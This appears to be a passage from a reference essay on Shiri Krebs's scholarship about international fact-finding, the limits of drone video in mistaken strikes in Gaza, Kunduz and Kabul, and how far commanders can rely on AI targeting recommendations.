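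The table also suggests that "legalization of truth" is too broad a name for the problem. "No violation" is a legal conclusion too, and it made people more willing to believe that their own soldiers had killed bystanders. The finding of guilt, rather than legal language as such, seems to put people off.

The "no conclusion" version is a flawed comparison because it told readers that the evidence was too limited and inconclusive to support a conclusion, which is itself a good reason to doubt the facts. A report that simply left out the verdict might have been more convincing, but the experiment didn't test one.

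In Israel, average belief was 10 to 12 points higher for ministry reports than for otherwise identical UN reports, depending on which of the article's calculations is used. When the report drew no legal conclusion, average belief was 55.7 for the ministry's version and 38.5 for the UN's. Replacing "war crimes" with "violation" raised belief by only about five points. A UN mission that dropped legal conclusions entirely would probably still not have convinced most of this audience.

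Readers may also trust the facts less because a verdict changes their view of the investigators, even if they don't feel their identity is threatened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the UN is biased, and would have 80% confidence in its facts if it is fair and 30% if it is biased. The reader's overall confidence is then 55%. The reader also thinks a biased UN would allege war crimes in 80% of such cases and a fair one in 40%. After reading the allegation, the reader puts the chance of bias at about 67%, and confidence in the facts falls to about 47%. That drop is about as large as some of the differences in the table, and it doesn't require any need to protect the nation's image. The higher anger ratings fit Krebs's account better, but they don't rule out this explanation.

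Krebs acknowledges that the results cover one society and one small incident, and that people normally hear about such reports through the news. About 73% of the Israeli respondents thought they were reading a real report. Respondents also answered immediately after a single reading, and some people may call a report false to defend the army, whatever they privately believe.

Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. In a 2014 study, the political scientist Jacob Ausderan found in observational data that people exposed to reports of abuses by their own government took a more negative view of its record, as supporters of naming and shaming would expect. The experimental part of the study found no significant effect.

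### Uncertainty and disbelief

Krebs's examples include both rejection of claims that the evidence has established and reasonable doubt about claims that it leaves open. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The UN mission in Afghanistan concluded that the attack lasted about an hour, while US Central Command put it at 30 minutes. Because the investigators disagreed, members of the public had good reason to be unsure how long it lasted.

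The same applies to part of the dispute over Razan al-Najjar, a Palestinian paramedic killed during the Gaza border protests in June 2018. It was clear that Israeli fire had killed her, but investigators disagreed about whether a soldier had aimed at her and whether the bullet had ricocheted. Those questions were still open when Krebs wrote about the case.

Disbelief is clearer in the former Yugoslavia, where the legal scholar Marko Milanovic found from opinion polls that each ethnic group kept to its own version of the war even after an international criminal tribunal had given binding judgments. The tribunal had full judicial powers and applied a criminal standard of proof, so fact-finding missions would probably not persuade such audiences just by becoming more like courts.

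More witnesses, better records and access to the site can reduce uncertainty, but they may do little to reduce disbelief, which depends more on whom people trust. Krebs's surveys measured something between uncertainty and disbelief. Respondents saw a short summary and could not check the evidence, so their answers reflected trust in a report rather than denial of something they had good reason to know.

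### Designing a mission around its purpose

Krebs (2018), in *Designing international fact-finding*, uses the Goldstone mission to argue that yes-or-no legal categories are poorly suited to contested events. People might agree on how many died or what killed them, but a legal report shifts the debate to abstract norms and the threat they pose to national identity. A single verdict can also hide differences in certainty. Investigators might be sure of the death toll and the weapon used, but only be guessing about what the commander knew.

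Krebs proposes that fact-finding missions stop treating legal truth as the only kind of truth. She suggests they rank their goals and choose procedures that suit the main goal, taking into account who takes part and whom the audience trusts. She also wants missions to be humbler about calling their findings indisputable. That is good advice when the evidence is uncertain, but a mission that understates its confidence in strong evidence gives deniers an excuse to reject its findings.

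The 2017 article gives examples of how a fact-finding body's design could match its purpose. A body meant to hold people accountable should look like a court and have powers of enforcement. One meant to promote reconciliation could follow South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which recorded personal stories and public discussion alongside physical evidence. For Kunduz, Krebs suggests the kind of no-blame inquiry that safety experts recommend in medicine and aviation, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

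Others had criticised the design of missions before Krebs. Bassiouni (2001) complained that improvised methods produced "haphazard and limited results", and Grace (2013), in *The Design and Planning of Monitoring, Reporting, and Fact-Finding Missions*, found many disagreements about how planners should weigh different factors. Krebs adds evidence about how audiences react. But her surveys did not test truth commissions or blameless inquiries, so the case for those models rests on research from other settings.

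Her evidence also covers only some of the purposes of fact-finding missions. Prosecutors need to know which acts might be crimes, so a report without legal categories would be less useful to them. Even a legal report cannot replace their own investigation. Judges at the International Criminal Court made a similar point in 2013, when they criticised a prosecutor for relying heavily on press articles and reports by campaign groups.

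Victims may want the legal finding that the accused society resents. The Nation's *Goldstone's Legacy for Israel* describes people in Gaza who believed that Israel had complete impunity until Goldstone arrived as "a representative of the law". *A History of False Hope*, a book on inquiries into Palestine, reports that when the UN set up another inquiry in 2018, its human rights chief hoped the truth would "lead to justice". Krebs's samples contained only members of the accused societies, so they cannot show what victims would lose if a mission left out legal findings.

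A report may also put pressure on a government even when its own public does not. Research on whether shaming reduces abuses has produced conflicting results, and Krebs's surveys measured public attitudes rather than state behaviour. She argues that shared beliefs about a war matter in themselves, because rigid ones help keep conflicts going. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, also values fact-finding missions for building an agreed account of events, though it concedes that each side usually picks the parts that suit it.

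These proposals are in tension with Krebs's work on targeted killing, where she wanted a committee that could find violations of the law and recommend criminal investigations. The two are compatible if one body reports the facts and another decides whether the law was broken. *Law Wars* suggests something similar, with a mission reporting the facts first and leaving the legal conclusions to courts or to a later date. This seems sensible where a court is likely to take up the case. In Gaza in 2009 that was doubtful, and if the mission had postponed the legal question, nobody might ever have answered it.

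## From intelligence reports to drone video and AI

Planners now get many of their facts about a strike from software and live video. Krebs first criticized this practice in her 2017 article on targeted killing, when discussing FAST-CD, a program the US military uses to estimate collateral damage.

### Collateral damage software

FAST-CD predicts what a particular weapon will do to a particular target, using field tests, records of past strikes and physics-based models. Planners estimate how many people will be in range from a population density table with separate figures for day, night and special events. Krebs accepts that these methods standardise decisions and reduce some human errors. But the estimates depend on the quality of the intelligence behind them, and the software does not account for unreliable intelligence or changes on the ground. Suspects also move often, which leaves agencies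 little time to study who lives around them.

She argues that such an elaborate calculation creates an "illusion of robustness" and discourages officials from using common sense. To take an example that is not hers, suppose the table gives an average of four people for a certain type of house at night. If 60 out of 100 such houses are empty and the other 40 hold ten people each, the average is correct, but no house has four people in it. A commander who treats the average as a fact about one house may see no reason to check whether that house is empty.

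As a remedy, Krebs proposes supplementing software with common sense, which might have helped the people in the shacks beside Shehadeh's house. But this safeguard is vague, because intuition is subject to the same biases as formal assessment.

### Predictions that look like facts

In the chapter *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counterterrorism Decision-Making* (2021), Krebs extends the criticism to counterterrorism in general. The predictive technologies she means include surveillance, satellite and drone imaging, big data analytics and automated algorithms, according to AVERT's announcement of a talk on the same research, *Counterterrorism & Predictive Technologies with Dr. Shiri Krebs*.

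Her main claim is that people treat these systems' outputs as objective, complete and neutral, although subjective and speculative judgements went into them. Someone has to decide, for instance, which data to collect, what behaviour counts as suspicious and how high a score should trigger action. A commander who receives only a name or a marked building cannot see those choices.

The chapter also argues that these technologies make uncertainty the normal basis for decisions. Krebs thinks counterterrorism has moved from the approach of a court, which asks whether the evidence proves an accusation, towards that of an administrator, who may act on an assessment of risk. She partly blames the UN Security Council, whose sanctions system relies on low standards of proof and, in her view, helps to justify similar standards on the battlefield.

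Krebs also claims that officials blame technology for human mistakes, so nobody answers for them. Her examples in *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism* (Krebs, 2021), a short companion piece, only partly support this. She writes that investigators mainly attributed the attack on the Kunduz hospital to technical malfunctions. But in its report, the US military blamed human errors "compounded by process and equipment failures", and 16 people faced disciplinary or administrative measures. An Australian air strike that killed two civilians in Mosul in 2017 fits her complaint about accountability better, because the Australian military declared its actions lawful without disclosing what had caused the error.

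### Three kinds of problem with aerial video

In *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) examines the images that drones and other aircraft send to commanders during an operation. She divides the problems into technical, cognitive and human-technical ones.

Technical problems come from the equipment, regardless of who uses it. A camera covers a limited area for a limited time, often without sound. An infrared sensor shows warm bodies at night but not colours, so a crew that relies on it cannot see a red cross on a roof.

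Cognitive problems are biases that affect how people interpret any evidence. Confirmation bias, for example, can make ordinary errands look like preparation for an attack. Krebs also discusses anchoring (adjusting too little from a first estimate), availability (overrating dangers that come easily to mind) and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a familiar pattern).

Human-technical problems arise or get worse when people work with machines. Video tends to draw attention away from written and spoken reports. Krebs cites a simulated emergency by John McGuirl and colleagues, in which nearly all participants missed important changes that other sources reported but the images did not show. In another experiment, soldiers on patrol who received video from an unmanned vehicle ahead of them were slower to orient themselves and respond to threats.

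This group also includes automation bias, the tendency to trust machine-generated information more than it deserves. People may follow a wrong prompt, or miss a danger because no alarm went off. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks points out that if a system does not flag a target as protected, people may take that as approval to attack. Krebs also applies the term to drone video. This stretches it a little, because a camera doesn't make recommendations, and the term is a much better fit for software that labels targets.

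Finally, she argues that the view from above dehumanises people by hiding what makes them individuals. This is plausible, but much of her evidence is soldiers' language, such as a commander's impression that Kunduz was "swarming with insurgents".

### Four strikes that went wrong

Krebs applies these categories to two Israeli and two American operations, using what the militaries released about their own investigations.

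| Strike | What the images showed | What the military inferred | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Samouni house, Gaza, 5 January 2009 | Five men holding long objects | Fighters with rocket-propelled grenades | Men with firewood, outside a house sheltering about 100 relatives |
| Gaza beach, 16 July 2014 | Figures running into a compound | Hamas operatives fetching ammunition | Boys aged 10 and 11 |
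| Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | A large compound with a covered gate | The building that US ground forces had described | A Doctors Without Borders hospital |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | A white Toyota making stops and picking up containers | An Islamic State car bomb | An aid worker carrying water |

According to intelligence before the Kabul strike, the Afghan branch of Islamic State would attack the airport with a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Everyone was tense after a deadly attack there three days earlier. Drones spotted a white Corolla heading to a compound that analysts linked to the group, and followed it for about eight hours. Analysts called the driving evasive and, because the driver handled his cargo carefully, assumed he was loading explosives. They also noticed a motorcycle nearby, and when a gate closed behind the car, they took the courtyard for a staging point. The strike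 killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

The US military defended the strike until the *New York Times* challenged its account. An official inquiry then found "execution errors" and confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. Krebs points out that after officials had approved the strike, a report came in that the attackers would wait until the next day. The team went ahead anyway because it did not want to lose sight of the car. The partly redacted investigation file records no attempt to check the licence plate or identify the driver.

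This reference's own calculation shows how much depended on interpretation. Suppose the analysts began with a 10% chance that this was the car bomb, and then saw four suspicious signs: the driving, the cargo, the motorcycle and the closed gate. If each sign is three times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, and the signs are independent, the chance rises to 90%. If each is only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to about 19%. The same video supports either figure, depending on how the analysts believe ordinary drivers in Kabul behave, which they could not have learned by watching one car for eight hours.

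On the Gaza beach, Israeli intelligence expected Hamas operatives to meet at a compound in the harbour, where the military had bombed a container the day before. Drone operators saw figures run towards the container and identified them as operatives. One missile killed a boy in the compound, and another hit the others as they fled along the public beach. Four boys died, and four other children were injured. After the first missile, the operators asked by radio where the compound ended, because they were worried about civilians on the beach. Nobody appears to have answered, according to the documents Krebs studied.

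Israel's military lawyers found no violation, and in 2022 the High Court rejected a petition against closing the case. The Attorney General's office accepted that an observer on the ground could easily see that the figures were children, but held that the legal test was the perspective of the person who approved the attack using the aerial view. The state said its forces could not have recognised the boys as children from the video, but also said the forces had used the video to make sure no civilians were present.

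Krebs asks why the military chose, as its main precaution, a tool that could not distinguish children from adults. This is probably the best question in the article. If boys and men look the same on the screen, failing to see children is not evidence that none are present. The Shehadeh commission's demand for positive information encouraged the same mistake, though Krebs does not make this comparison. An intelligence officer also testified to a "feeling" that the figures were adults, because children run differently, which shows the limits of common sense as a safeguard.

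The army already had the missing information when it shelled the Al-Samouni house, killing 21 people. Soldiers had ordered the extended family to gather there the day before, and the ground battalion knew this. Krebs thinks the threat in a grainy image drew attention away from this knowledge, though the investigation did not say whether anyone had considered it.

The crew at Kunduz flew a gunship rather than a drone. Their sensors first pointed to an empty field, so they looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital about 300 metres away. When they re-aimed the sensors at the original coordinates, they saw the correct building. They asked the ground force for a better description, heard that the target had an arch-shaped gate, and decided that the hospital's covered entrance matched. A list of protected sites had not fully loaded before take-off, and infrared could not show the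 hospital's flag. But the crew had seen the correct building and asked for clarification, so better equipment alone might not have saved the hospital.

### What video does to the legal tests

Video provides evidence about who the people are, which matters for the rule of distinction, and about how many bystanders are at risk, which matters for proportionality. It also affects what precautions the law requires, because what is feasible depends partly on an army's equipment. Krebs cites Michael Schmitt's argument that better-equipped forces may have a greater duty of care.

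Vivid video can also make people surer than the evidence warrants. A 2023 update to the US military's law of war manual lists visual identification by surveillance platforms among the possible ways to verify a target. Krebs replies that images also bring new uncertainty about what the sensor missed and how to interpret what it recorded.

In the beach strike, decision-makers used the same video to identify the threat, as their precaution, and to estimate that no bystanders would be harmed. Formally separate legal tests give much less protection when one misreading can make them all fail. Looking again through the same camera would not count as an independent search.

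Krebs also criticises Schmitt and Schauss's formula for treating commanders as rational. This objection is stronger against how people would use the formula than against the formula itself. Suppose the formula requires 75% confidence in the target's identity and the evidence supports 60%, but a biased commander is 90% confident. The strike would meet the threshold only because the commander entered 90% instead of 60%.

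In *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, a 2022 Lieber Institute post, Krebs suggests that visual technology may shape what "reasonable commander" means. The standard could become stricter if reasonableness depends on the tools an army has, since a commander with a good sensor must then use it. It could become looser if reasonableness depends only on what the chosen tool showed, since a poor sensor then becomes an excuse. The Attorney General's reasoning about the beach comes close to this second view. It seems better to also ask whether the choice of sensor was reasonable.

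### Remedies and caveats

Krebs proposes that militaries tell decision-makers what their sensors cannot show and pass on disagreements about what the images mean. Staff would routinely compare video with other sources, and training would cover the limits of the aerial view and the biases it can trigger. Investigators would study how people and machines worked together and examine any gap between what commanders expected and what happened.

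The cases most clearly support routine comparison, since a call to the ground battalion might have saved the Al-Samouni family. The evidence for training is weaker. In 2022, the US Defense Department told its agencies to review training for imagery analysts as part of an effort to reduce bias, but Krebs cites no trial showing that such training prevents mistaken strikes.

Krebs calls her evidence anecdotal. She chose cases in which video had contributed to an error and the military had released enough information to study, so the cases cannot show how often video misleads commanders or how often it prevents a bad strike. She does not claim that commanders would do better without video, which she says provides essential information about targets and civilians.

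Another weakness is that her psychological labels fit almost any error in hindsight. She suggests that confirmation bias, anchoring, availability and representativeness may all have affected the Kabul strike. Confirmation bias is the most convincing of these explanations because military investigators identified it themselves after interviewing the analysts.

### Krebs on AI

Krebs herself connects the video cases to AI. In her 2021 companion piece, she notes that governments are investing in combat drones with AI targeting systems, and recommends studying past failures to learn how to integrate the technology into human decisions. Her staff page, Deakin University's *Professor Shiri Krebs*, lists a 2024 keynote at the German armed forces' leadership academy on "Algorithms, Avatars, and the Remaking of Global Counterterrorism". She uses "avatar" to mean a picture of a person built from data,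 which replaces the real person in the decision and which nobody can effectively refute. This resembles her 2015 complaint that people on target lists cannot challenge the secret intelligence against them.

An AI decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions to a human, who makes the decision. Krebs discussed the human's role at a Canberra conference in October 2024, which Breaking Defense covered in *Aussies grappling with AI's role in cyber threat decision making*. Peter Anstee, an Australian official on the same panel, said his government's approach was always to have a decision-maker in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. Krebs answered that human control comes in degrees and the real question is "what can this human do?" She gave the example of a person who must respond to targets from 300 drones at once. With an hour to review 300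 targets, that person would have 12 seconds for each.

Krebs also said that an algorithm's decisions are unaccountable because nobody can trace its reasoning, which goes too far. A military can record what data a system used, what it recommended and who approved it, even if nobody can explain how the system weighed the data. A state can also be responsible for using a system it does not understand. Her other point came from interviews with intelligence analysts, who worried that they would lose their skills as AI took over collection and analysis. The interviews are evidence of that worry, but they did not measure whether analysts' skills had declined.

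Like Krebs, Dorsey and Bo (2025) are interested in systems that leave the decision to a person. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, they argue that the debate has focused on autonomous weapons and given comparatively little attention to decision support. They cover the whole targeting cycle, in which forces choose, approve and strike targets and then assess the results, while Krebs's four cases mostly concern the final hours or minutes. The wider view is useful because software can shape a target list long before a commander sees it.

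### Relying on an unexplained recommendation

The following analysis is this reference's own. Suppose a commander uses a system that identifies a man as a probable fighter but gives no reasons. Relying on that advice is not automatically unreasonable. Commanders trust many instruments they could not explain because someone has tested them in similar conditions. Targeting software is hard to test well, since armies often never learn who the dead really were.

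A system can perform well in tests and still flag mostly civilians. In a city of a million adults, 2,000 of them fighters, a system that correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of the civilians would flag 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians. Only about 15% of the people on its list would be fighters. To raise that to 90% without removing any fighters, human reviewers would have to reject about 98% of the civilians on the list. Reviewers who have 12 seconds for each name and tend to trust the machine are unlikely to do that.

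An explanation would help because it shows the commander what to check. If the system flagged the man because his phone was often near those of known fighters, someone can look for an innocent reason, such as that he drives a taxi. Because commanders have a duty to verify targets, one who has time for an independent check but skips it probably acts unreasonably, however accurate the system is. Under sudden fire, relying on the system alone might be defensible if the commander knew its error rate in such conditions.

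Saying that a commander makes the final decision is therefore a weak defence. It identifies who is answerable, but it does not show that the commander had good grounds for the decision or a real opportunity to disagree.

Krebs's 2015 threshold would be even harder for such a system to meet. A score showing that a man resembles known fighters, however accurate, does not identify a current attack, so it could not meet that threshold alone. Cohen and Mimran do not require proof of a specific plot, so they could give the score some weight as part of the concrete evidence they do require.
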